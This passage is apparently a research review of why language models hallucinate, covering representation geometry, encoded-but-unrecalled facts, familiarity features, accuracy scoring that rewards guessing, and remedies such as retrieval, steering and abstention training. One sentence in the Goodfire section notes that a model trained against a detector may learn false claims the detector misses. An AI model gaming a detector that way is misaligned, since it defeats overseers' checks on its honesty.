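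The direction also varied by dataset. The mean shifts from different datasets were almost at right angles, with an average similarity of about 0.12, while those from two halves of the same dataset, split by topic, had a similarity of 0.85. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that different types of hallucination have different geometry. However, the two halves also share a format and writing style, so the direction may partly reflect how each dataset was made.

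The most important limit is that the direction learned from prepared answers failed on answers that a model had generated itself. On 817 such answers from a version of Qwen2.5-7B, it had an AUROC of 0.477, no better than chance. The mean shift for the model's own answers was nearly at right angles to it. A direction that separates true and false text written by others may therefore reveal little about how a model comes to hallucinate.

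### Whether the geometry is a cause or a trace

Shi and colleagues distinguish evidence that a representation contains information from evidence that the network uses it. A detector can provide only the first kind. To get the second, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

In a small experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, Lee and colleagues added different amounts of the mean-shift direction to the internal state in one layer. They then measured how often the model chose the true answer to multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Accuracy rose when the state was pushed one way along this direction and fell when it was pushed the other way, with a total difference of 5.8 percentage points. Ten random directions gave accuracies between 32.1% and 34.2%. The strongest push towards truthfulness gave higher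 accuracy than all ten, and the strongest push the other way gave lower accuracy than all ten.

This is some evidence that the direction affects answers, but it comes from one model and one dataset, and even at the best setting the model got most questions wrong. The paper also describes the experiment inconsistently. It defines the direction as pointing from factual to hallucinated answers, but describes adding it as a move away from hallucination. If the formulas are correct as printed, pushing the model towards the average hallucinated answer made it more truthful, which would contradict the paper's interpretation.

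The same experiment gives a reason not to treat detectors as explanations. When Lee and colleagues repeated it with the direction used by their more accurate full classifier, the model's accuracy stayed between 32.5% and 33.0%, with no steady trend. This direction was better at identifying hallucinations but had less influence on the model's answers.

Even a large and consistent effect would show only that the model uses information along that direction when it chooses an answer. It would not show that crowding causes hallucination, because the original error could still have come from a missing fact, which left the model in a state that happens to lie on the hallucinated side.

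To test whether crowding causes false statements, researchers would have to reduce the overlap between concepts in a language model, keep the training data the same, and count the model's false statements. Stevinson and colleagues did the equivalent for adversarial examples by giving their small network more dimensions. In a language model, however, adding dimensions usually also adds memory, which could itself reduce errors. A fair test would have to compare models that can store the same amount of information but differ in how much their concepts overlap.

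## Facts stored but not recalled, and guesses made instead of abstaining

When a language model gets a fact wrong, either it never stored the fact or it stored the fact but failed to recall it. Missing data can explain only the first case. The second could be explained by interference between concepts, or by training text that always states the fact in the same way. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measures how often each case occurs in 13 models, using facts from Wikipedia. In the title, "empty shelves" refers to the first case and "lost keys" to the second.

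### How to tell whether a model has stored a fact

Outside researchers cannot inspect the parameters of a model like GPT-5, so Calderon and colleagues used the model's behaviour to test whether it had stored a fact. One of the facts they used comes from the article on Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

To test whether a model had encoded this fact, they gave it the start of the article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and had it continue the text. This imitates pretraining. Chatbots sometimes continue a text in an unexpected direction, so in a second task they gave the model the same passage and then asked for the bassist's name.

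To test whether the model knew the fact, the researchers asked it four questions without the passage. They asked for the bassist in two differently worded direct questions, and for the band in two reverse questions that gave the bassist's name.

Each model answered every question eight times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers. The grade for a question is

g = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

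A fact counts as encoded if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two tasks with a passage, and as known if g is above 0.5 on all four questions without one. Some models can generate intermediate text before their final answer, which Calderon and colleagues call thinking. They turned thinking off when testing encoding, so that a model could not work out the answer from other facts. They tested knowledge with thinking on and with it off.

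The table shows the results for five of the models, as percentages of the 2,150 facts. It leaves out facts that a model had not encoded and knew only with thinking, which made up 1% or less.

| Model | Not encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
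| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

The passage did not contain Paterson's name, so a model that reliably supplied it had almost certainly learned it in training. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 98% and 95% of the facts, respectively. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and thinking reduced these figures to 11% and 12%. Facts that GPT-5 had not encoded made up only about one in eight of those it didn't know without thinking, and one in four with thinking. Missing facts therefore cannot explain most of these models' errors on this test.

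In Google's open Gemma 3 models, encoding failures fell from 85% with 1 billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion. Wikipedia is probably in the training text of both models, so the small model's failures suggest too little memory or too few repetitions rather than absent facts. The larger model may also have trained on more text, so size may not be the only difference.

Recall seems to improve with model size. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, the 1-billion-parameter model directly recalled about 6% of the facts it had encoded, and the 27-billion-parameter model about 47%. They nevertheless conclude that a larger model stores more but does not necessarily recall better. Recall failures remain common in the larger model partly because it has encoded many more facts to recall.

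### Rare facts and reverse questions

The earlier studies of accuracy on rare facts could not distinguish facts a model had never stored from facts it had stored but could not recall. Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, taken from the 20% of pages with the fewest views, with popular facts, taken from the 20% with the most. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, and it directly recalled 63.3% of the stored rare facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones.

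Multiplying these rates shows that the model directly recalled about 60% of all the rare facts and 84% of all the popular ones. If it had encoded rare facts as often as popular ones, the 60% would have risen only to 63%, so most of the gap comes from failing to recall facts it had encoded. The smaller Gemma models had much larger gaps in encoding, so the older models in the earlier studies may have lacked many rare facts.

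Reverse questions were also harder to answer. GPT-5 answered the direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, but the reverse ones for only 74%. This looks like the reversal curse, which is usually taken to mean that the model has learned the connection in only one direction.

However, the difficulty disappeared when Calderon and colleagues offered four possible answers. Reverse questions were then easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. This suggests that the models had stored a connection they could recognise but not produce. Recognition is an easier test, though. The answer to a reverse question is often the title of the Wikipedia page, so it might stand out among less familiar alternatives even if the model only weakly associates the two names.

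### How far the result extends

Part of the gap between encoding and knowledge comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but it counts as known only if the model passes all of four tests. Suppose a model passes every test 90% of the time, with or without a passage, and the results are independent. Then 99% of the facts would count as encoded, but only 66% as known. If the pass rate is 80% for rare facts, the encoded share falls only to 96%, while the known share falls to 41%.

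Real results for the same fact are not independent, so this example exaggerates the problem. Under an easier standard of knowledge that counts only the two direct questions, GPT-5 still failed on 17% of the facts it had encoded. That is more than three times the number of facts it had not encoded. Raising the threshold for encoding from 0.5 to 0.99 made little difference to the strongest models, so a few lucky answers do not explain their success with passages.

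The choice of facts limits the result more. Calderon and colleagues looked for facts that models were likely to have encoded, and they used Wikipedia because developers are likely to include it in training data, so even their rare facts appear in an encyclopedia. Their study therefore shows that recall can fail when data are not missing, but it doesn't measure how often data are missing when someone asks about a private person's birthday or a company's internal records.

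Poor recall could also come from too little variety in the training data. Calderon and colleagues argue that recall depends on the conditions in which a model learned a fact, and gets worse when a question differs from them. A model may therefore struggle to recall a fact that its training text presents in only one context or direction. Popular facts probably appear in more contexts and in both directions, which would explain why models recall them better. Calderon and colleagues suggest adding generated questions and answers to the pretraining data.

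Rewording a question made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons, so a lack of varied wording in the training text is probably not the main problem. But both wordings were questions, while encyclopedia text consists of statements. The study did not vary the training text or measure overlap between the models' concepts, so its results don't show whether uniform training text or interference causes the failures.

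### How thinking helps a model recall a fact

Thinking helps models recall facts such as a bassist's name, though the reason is less obvious than in mathematics, where one step leads to the next. In models designed for thinking, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but couldn't recall without thinking, and less than 20% of those they had not encoded. In Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall by 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones. In GPT-5, it narrowed the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

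In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated how thinking helps models recall facts. They tested three models whose thinking could be turned on and off, using two sets of 1,000 questions, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions required only one fact. Thinking did not help more on the questions that required several facts, so breaking complicated questions into steps was probably not the main reason it helped.

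They measured the chance that at least one of up to 100 answers to a question was correct. Thinking raised this chance in every model and on both sets, and in some cases almost doubled it. A model can also raise this chance by guessing more widely, so the increase alone doesn't prove better recall. But Calderon and colleagues found that models designed for thinking also became more consistently correct, which wider guessing would not explain. When they only prompted Gemma models to reason step by step, the models got at least one answer right more often but became less consistent.

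Gekhman and colleagues found two ways thinking helps. The first is that the extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers, whatever their content, because a language model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original text. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Using the sentence only once helped less. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

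When asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model answered 2019 without thinking and 2018, the correct year, with thinking. Its thinking only restated the question and planned a web search that it could not perform. The model also gave the correct year when it was given meaningless filler text instead.

Filler of any length helped less than real thinking, so the content of the thinking also matters. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had written while thinking, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the rest back to the model with thinking turned off. These facts helped more than filler of similar length. The researchers call this effect factual priming, in which related facts make the answer easier to retrieve. The passages in the Wikipedia study may have helped in the same way.

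Their example is a question about the tenth king of Nepal, which the model answered correctly after listing the first nine. The list helps partly by association, but it also lets the model exclude nine kings. In other cases, thinking helps the model calculate rather than recall. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 across ten attempts. The related reasoning model R1 spelled out the word and counted one D.

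The facts a model writes while thinking may be false. Gekhman and colleagues checked them using the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of final answers were correct when all of these facts were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions could produce both false intermediate facts and false answers, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared answers to the same question. They plotted accuracy after false intermediate facts against accuracy after true ones. A slope of 1 would mean no effect, and they found slopes of 0.84 and 0.86. The real effect may be weaker, because some groups had as few as ten answers and random variation in small groups also lowers the slope. It is still plausible that one hallucination sometimes leads to another.

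*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on trivia and search-engine questions and found that, by default, they did not reason in the way that best retrieves facts. This may be because developers usually train such models on problems like mathematics and coding.

Thinking also leaves many errors uncorrected. Gemini 2.5 Flash had encoded 91% of the facts in the Wikipedia study, but even with thinking it answered only about 28% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions correctly. Gekhman and colleagues did not test how many of the facts needed for SimpleQA-Verified it had encoded, so missing data could account for a much larger share of the errors there than in the Wikipedia study.

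### Why a familiar name can lead to a false answer

A model that cannot produce a fact could still say "I don't know". In the Wikipedia study, fewer than 5% of responses gave only a partial answer or no gradable answer, so most recall failures were false statements. The prompts asked for only the answer, which probably discouraged abstention. But chatbots also make up facts when nobody has told them to be brief.

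In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found part of the mechanism that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, answers or abstains. They estimated how much each of the model's features contributed to its next word. Features are directions in the model's internal representations that correspond to recognisable concepts.

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model answered that it could not find a record of him. A group of "can't answer" features produced this reply. They seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. For Michael Jordan, features that respond to well-known people suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "basketball". Outside the chat format, where it behaves more like a base model, it completed a sentence about Batkin's sport with "pickleball".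 Post-training had therefore trained the assistant to abstain when it did not recognise a name.

The researchers tested this by changing the features directly. Activating the features for known people in the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Suppressing them in the question about Jordan sometimes made it output words expressing uncertainty.

They then studied a hallucination they had not induced. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. It answered the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, by saying that it could not confidently name one. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the features for known people, though the model apparently could not recall a paper of his. When the researchers strongly suppressed those features, the model abstained.

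This explains a false statement more directly than the geometric studies do, because changing the features changed the answer. It suggests that a familiar name was enough to trigger an answer, even without the particular fact. If this is common, hallucination may be most frequent for moderately famous people, whose names appear often enough to be familiar but whose individual details are rare. The theory of missing facts by itself instead predicts that errors increase steadily with obscurity.

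The evidence comes from only a few prompts to one model. The researchers often had to change features by much more than their normal activity to affect the answer, and activating the features for unfamiliar names did not by itself stop the model answering about Jordan. They had therefore found only part of the mechanism. But *Do I Know This Entity?* independently found directions that indicate whether a model recognises a person or film. Changing a model's internal state along these directions could make it refuse questions about familiar subjects or invent details about unfamiliar ones. The directions came from a base model but also worked in its chat version, so post-training may have connected these existing directions to newly learned refusals.

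Models vary widely in how reliably they abstain when they don't know an answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about 200 invented species names, with a prompt that allowed "NA" as an answer. The models correctly answered "NA" 66% of the time. GPT-5 nano invented information for 0.5% of the names, while Llama 3.2 3B did so for 92%. No model could have learned facts about these species, so missing facts cannot explain the difference between the models.

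Invented names are probably an easy case for abstaining, because they should not activate the model's features for familiar names. A model that abstains on every invented name might still make up a paper by Karpathy, because his name is familiar.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the remaining problem to how researchers score language models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being correct, so its expected score is higher than the zero for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues proved that under this kind of scoring, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever information the model has about the answer.

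Ranking models by accuracy can put a model that guesses above one that makes fewer false statements. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and abstains on the rest. It scores 60 and makes no false statements. A second model answers the same 60 correctly but guesses on the other 40, with a 20% chance of being right each time. On average, it scores 68 and makes 32 false statements.

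A penalty for wrong answers can reverse this. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score of a guess is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if p is greater than t. The table applies the formula to a guess with a 20% chance of being right. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

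| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Expected score of the guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −7.0 |

With a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, the model that abstains still scores 60 on the 100 questions, while the one that guesses falls to 36. Some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated because different uses call for different levels of caution, and a model cannot choose the best response unless the penalty is stated.

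Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine, including tests of science, mathematics and programming, gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate answers from 1 to 10, and its guidelines suggest that admitting ignorance could score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. They argue that adding a few tests for hallucination will not help much while the main ones reward guessing. Giving models a search engine does not remove the incentive either, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search fails.

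The argument has become more prominent since 2025. In April 2026, *Nature* published a revised version titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues), and the new title puts the scoring of models first. The paper still attributes the initial errors to pretraining and the rewards for guessing to accuracy tests.

### Objections to the scoring argument

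The proof shows which answers would maximise a test score, but it does not show that training makes models maximise it. A test can affect a model only if developers train on similar rewards or use scores to choose between versions. Both are plausible, but the proof does not establish either. In a talk, Santosh Vempala, one of the paper's four authors, called the 2025 work "entirely theoretical". For the 2026 version, the team also tested four leading models on 4,326 questions, varying the instructions about abstaining. An experiment like this can show how models respond to instructions, but not whether accuracy tests caused their usual behaviour.

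Kalai and colleagues also point out that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, but less so after this form of post-training, which rewards preferred outputs. But the only possible answers were A, B, C and D, so the comparison is weak evidence about why a model guesses when it could abstain. The reward in that training may also have had little to do with public tests.

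In the study of invented species, models' hallucination rates ranged from 0.5% to 92%, even though their developers compete on many of the same popular tests. Scoring therefore cannot determine the rate by itself, and some developers have evidently taught their models to abstain despite it. This fits the more modest claim by Kalai and colleagues that current tests make hallucination harder to reduce. They also acknowledge that their three categories of correct, incorrect and "I don't know" leave out hedged answers and treat a biography with one false detail the same as one with ten.

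A penalty would also discourage only the guesses that a model can identify as likely to be wrong. In the Karpathy example, the model's signal for a known answer was misleading. In Guo and Li's theory of limited memory, some false statements get the same score as true ones, so no threshold can separate them.

Recall failures make it even harder to choose between answering and abstaining, because a model may store a fact that it is unlikely to recall at once. If GPT-5 had abstained on every Wikipedia fact it could not recall directly, it would have withheld the 21.5% it could recall by thinking. Calderon and colleagues note that to decide when to think, the model must detect that its first attempt at recall is inadequate.

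## Which remedies each explanation predicts, and what has worked

Each explanation of hallucination implies that some changes to a model should reduce its false statements and others should not. The table shows what each explanation predicts for six changes, assuming that the cause it proposes is the only one.

| Explanation | New facts added | Known facts repeated or rephrased | More parameters | External lookup | Altered representations | Penalties for wrong answers |
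|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | Fall | Stay | Stay | Fall | Stay | Fall |
| Limited memory | Rise | Fall for those facts | Fall | Fall | Stay | Stay |
| Representation geometry | Rise | Fall if contexts vary | Fall | Fall | Fall | Stay |
| Failed recall | Stay | Fall if rephrased | Stay | Fall | Fall | Fall |
| Rewarded guessing | Fall | Stay | Stay | Fall | Stay | Fall |

"Altered representations" here means changes to internal states that bring out the right answer. Changes that make a model decline to answer have the same effect as a penalty.

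If facts are missing from the training data, new text helps as long as it contains the facts people ask about. Repeating other facts, enlarging the model or rearranging its representations cannot supply the missing ones. Penalizing false statements can still reduce them, because the model can learn to abstain.

If a model has too little memory to store every fact, adding new facts leaves less room for the others, and repeating some facts helps the model retain them only by making it worse at retaining the rest. A penalty added in post-training comes too late to separate true statements from false ones that the model already scores just as high.

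Crowding should also get worse as a model learns more concepts, and ease as extra parameters add dimensions. Text that puts a fact in varied contexts lets training suppress interference across more combinations of concepts. A penalty will do little if interference looks the same as a real signal.

If the model has stored a fact but cannot recall it, adding new facts or enlarging the store should not help much. Rephrased text might help because it links the fact to more kinds of question. A penalty for false answers would replace them with abstentions, including on facts the model could have recalled on a second attempt.

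The rows for missing facts and rewarded guessing are identical because a model guesses only when it has a gap in its knowledge, and the last row is based on the assumption that this gap is a missing fact. Both explanations therefore predict that the same remedies will work, but only new facts or lookup would give the user the right answer.

### Adding and rewriting training text

The explanations disagree most about new facts. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of introducing new facts during fine-tuning in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-M on short factual questions and varied the share that the model could not already answer.

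The model learned the unknown answers slowly, and it got worse at other questions as it learned them. When every training question was unknown to it, the model still correctly answered about 96% of test questions on the facts it had originally known best if training stopped early, but only about 56% if training continued until it had learned the new answers.

The new facts are unlikely to have filled the memory of such a large model, so this result is weak evidence for the memory explanation. It fits rewarded guessing better, because each unknown question trained the model to state an answer it had no stored basis for, and the model may have learned to do the same elsewhere. The result is a reason not to add facts in a short final stage of training, but it provides little evidence about adding them in pretraining.

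For *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as subject, relation and object. They counted an error as a hallucination only if the right answer appeared word for word in the training data, so missing facts could not be the cause.

On the same training data, larger models and models trained for longer hallucinated less. Models of a given size hallucinated more when the data contained more facts. To get the hallucination rate on training facts down to 5%, a model had to be about ten times larger than the size usually considered optimal for a given amount of computing power, and it needed at least 20 passes through the data.

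These results match three predictions of the memory explanation. However, extra passes helped, which means that some errors came from too little training on each fact, not from a full memory. A side effect of the remedy was that the remaining hallucinations of larger models were harder for detectors to identify.

More recent work has changed how the training text presents the facts. In *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2025), Yang, Band and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B further training on 265 books and articles, about 1.3 million tokens, then asked it multiple-choice questions about the texts without giving it the texts to consult. One version of the model trained on the texts themselves, and another on paraphrases of them. A third trained on 455 million tokens of new passages by another language model, which had listed the people, places and ideas in each text and written about how they were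 related.

| Further training | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 39.5% |
| Original texts | 38.2% |
| Paraphrased texts | 43.1% |
| New passages about relations | 56.2% |

The original texts contained every fact needed to answer the questions, but training on them did not help. So adding a missing fact to the training data is not enough if it appears in only one form. GPT-4 got 51.3% right from memory, so the knowledge of the language model that wrote the passages cannot explain the whole gain.

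*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) had a model choose its own ways to study a document, such as paraphrasing it or writing questions about it. After training on the resulting text, a model with 8 billion parameters answered 66% of a set of difficult questions based on Wikipedia, compared with about 16% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same documents.

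Limited memory does not easily explain a fourfold gain with the same facts and the same number of parameters. Failed recall could explain it, and so could crowding, if crowding does less harm to facts the model has seen in many contexts. Neither experiment tested whether the rewritten text helped the model store the facts or recall them. Simple repetition is less promising, since Miao and Kearns found that it reduced hallucination in some models and increased it in others.

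The method takes a lot of compute. To cover all of Wikipedia, Lin and colleagues generated 1 trillion tokens, about 160 times as many as Wikipedia contains. The method also works only for documents that somebody has already identified as worth learning.

### Larger memories inside and outside the model

Adding parameters usually increases the computation needed to run a model, because the model uses most of them for each token. A memory layer avoids this by storing a large table of learned keys, each with a value attached, and using only a few entries at a time. For each token, the network computes a query, finds the few keys that match it best and adds their values to the token's representation.

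Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) tested this design in *Memory Layers at Scale*. A model with 1.3 billion ordinary parameters and 128 billion memory parameters approached the performance of Llama 2 7B, which was trained with about ten times as much computation. The gains were largest on factual questions, as the memory explanation predicts.

In January 2026, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek described a simpler table called Engram in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. The model uses the last few tokens of the text, such as the parts of a name, to compute which entries to read. The model with the table scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 5.0 points higher on a set of reasoning tests than a model with the same number of parameters and the same computation per token.

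Because both models had the same number of parameters, size cannot explain the difference. The researchers suggest that the table saves the network's early layers from reconstructing common phrases, which leaves more of the network for other work. When they switched the table off in the finished model, the model kept only 29% of its score on trivia questions but 93% of its score on a reading test that supplied the relevant text. So the model relied on the table for facts. The experiment doesn't show how many of an ordinary model's errors come from lacking such a table.

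External lookup has a larger effect than any of these designs. In retrieval, the best-known form, a search engine finds relevant text and adds it to the prompt. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a version of GPT-4o with web search correctly answered 90% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, compared with 38% for GPT-4o without search. The test suits search engines unusually well because its questions were chosen to have a single answer that could be confirmed online.

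Retrieval also introduces errors. Mallen and colleagues tested GPT-3 on questions about famous and obscure subjects, with and without retrieved text in its prompts. Adding the text corrected the model's answers to 17% of the questions but turned correct answers into wrong ones for another 10%. For most of that 10%, the retrieved passage didn't contain the answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed using retrieval only for less popular subjects, on which the model's own memory was poor.

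A model can still answer wrongly when it is given the right passage. Brunello lists three further problems: the retrieved text may distract the model from the question, the model may misread it, or the text may contain false or outdated information that the model does not detect. In one of his examples, the passage gives the height of the Eiffel Tower as 330 metres (1,083 feet), and the model answers 1,083 metres. Missing facts or limited memory do not explain that error, because the correct figure was in the prompt.

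A model may also answer without using the passage. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, proposes a check for this in which a separate network turns the question, the passage and the answer into points on a sphere. The check divides the angle between the answer and the question by the angle between the answer and the passage. A ratio below 1 means the answer is closer to the question, which suggests the model did not use the passage. On 10,000 questions, the ratio averaged 1.18 for answers that used the passage and 0.91 for hallucinated ones, and the AUROC averaged about 0.8 across five such networks.

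The test may overstate how well the method works, because ChatGPT wrote the false answers on request and, as Marín points out, text written that way carries traces of the instruction. He also predicts that this kind of geometry cannot separate a false answer from a true one with the same wording. For example, when a model is asked for the capital of Australia, the answers "Sydney" and "Canberra" produce nearly the same point.

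Every explanation in the table predicts that lookup will help, so its success tells us little about why a model was wrong without it. Text that contains the answer supplies a missing fact, and the model no longer has to store it. The text also gives the right concept a strong signal that interference is less likely to drown out, and it can help the model retrieve a fact it learned but failed to recall. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will be unsure less often.

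Testing a remedy is more informative when the explanations predict different effects. Thinking, for example, mostly recovers facts that a model has already stored, so an improvement from thinking is stronger evidence of failed recall than an improvement from search. The experiment by Yang and colleagues is useful for the same reason. Showing Llama the original texts raised its accuracy from 39.5% to about 60%, and training on the new passages achieved four fifths of that gain without any lookup. Training on the original texts achieved none of it, so the gain from training depended on the form in which the facts appeared.

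### Changing the model's internal states

Steering changes a model's answers without retraining it. In an early version, *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) looked for parts of a network whose activity differed between true and false answers, then pushed that activity in the "true" direction as the model wrote. On TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions, the share of answers from Alpaca, a small chat model, that were both true and informative rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

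A stronger push made the answers more truthful but less helpful. The loss of helpfulness is easy to overlook, since a model that answers every question with "I have no comment" makes no false statements. Such a model doesn't get a perfect score because answers must also be informative.

The gains were also much smaller on general knowledge, where the same method raised a related model's accuracy by less than 5 percentage points on each of three tests. A model that repeats a popular myth was probably trained on the correction too, so steering can make it give the correction instead, but steering cannot produce a birthday that the model never stored. The mean-shift experiment by Lee and colleagues also used questions about misconceptions.

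Steering does not change the overlaps between concepts, so it does not test whether crowding causes false statements. Its success with misconceptions is closer to what we would expect from failed recall, because the right answer was available but the model had not produced it.

A training method could change the geometry more directly. As a language model reads a sentence, its internal state moves with each token. Marín describes a 2026 method by Huang and colleagues that constrains this path to stay close to a straight line during training. The constraint adds neither facts nor parameters, so comparing models trained with and without it would help separate the effects of geometry from those of memory. If the constrained model made fewer errors, the constraint might have reduced the overlap between concepts, or it might only have helped the model learn more from the same text.

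In *Features as Rewards* (2026), researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, trained probes to identify claims that were likely to be false. Probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal state. The researchers then used the probes' output as the reward in reinforcement learning to teach Gemma 3 12B to withdraw or correct doubtful claims. The trained model was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original, and its scores on standard tests did not fall.

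That figure applies when the probes also run alongside the finished model and flag doubtful claims, which makes the model more expensive to use. A model rewarded according to a detector may also learn to make false claims that the detector misses. The result shows that the original model's internal state often contained signs that a claim was doubtful, but the model made the claim anyway. This is evidence against the view that true and false statements look the same in the model's internal state, at least for the claims that the probes caught. It is what one would expect if training had rewarded confident answers.

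### Training models to abstain

The simplest way to teach abstention is to change the answers in the training data. In their 2024 fine-tuning experiment, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues replaced the answers to questions the model did not know with "I don't know". The model trained on this data answered about 59% of test questions and got about 62% of those right. The table converts these figures into shares of all questions.

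| Training answers for unknown questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36% | 22% | 41% |

Wrong answers fell by more than half, but right answers also fell by about a sixth. The facts and the number of parameters did not change, so much of the original error rate came from the model answering when it could have declined.

Reinforcement learning can penalize wrong answers directly. In *TruthRL* (2025), Wei, Yang and colleagues gave a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. In Kalai and colleagues' scheme, that penalty corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. *TruthRL* reduced hallucinations by 28.9% across four tests of factual knowledge, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, which treats abstentions as errors. It worked with and without retrieval and on models from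 two families.

Wei and colleagues changed the scoring, and the model's behaviour changed in the predicted direction. This result answers the objection that a proof about the best test score does not show how training affects a model.

Another option is for the model to answer and state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, with a reward of

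c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence, between 0 and 1. A wrong answer given with a confidence of 0.9 costs 0.81 points, but with a confidence of 0.2 it costs only 0.04. If the chance of being right is p, the model gets the highest average reward by stating a confidence of exactly p. On one set of questions, this training reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.37 to 0.03 without making the model less accurate.

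Stating a confidence level with each answer lets a model give correct answers that a strict abstention policy would withhold. But it only helps users who notice the stated confidence, and it doesn't correct the wrong answers.

Commercial models can make far fewer false statements when they abstain more often. In September 2025, OpenAI published SimpleQA results for two of its small reasoning models. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. The two models gave about the same number of correct answers, but o4-mini gave nearly three times as many incorrect ones. The models differ in other ways too, so abstention training may not account for the whole gap.

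### How often leading models hallucinate in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test of factual recall called AA-Omniscience, with difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. It counts wrong answers and abstentions separately. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

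wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

The hallucination rate here is the share of false answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. A model that answers 99 of 100 questions correctly and the last one falsely has a hallucination rate of 100%.

When the test appeared in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, giving almost as many wrong answers as right ones. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), Claude 4.1 Opus came first because of its low hallucination rate, while the OpenAI and xAI models just behind it ranked high because they were more accurate. xAI's Grok 4 was the most accurate, possibly because it had more parameters and used more computation in pretraining.

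A year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67. It gets 79% of the questions right, so it must get about 12% wrong. The rise is not due to an easier test. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced questions that had become too easy with new ones and found that models scored 2 points lower on average on the new version.

The table gives results for five models as percentages. For the first four, the percentage of wrong answers is calculated from accuracy and hallucination rate. For Fable 5.2, the percentage of wrong answers and the hallucination rate are calculated from accuracy and net score.

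| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Old | 65 | 22 | 13 | 64 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Old | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73 |
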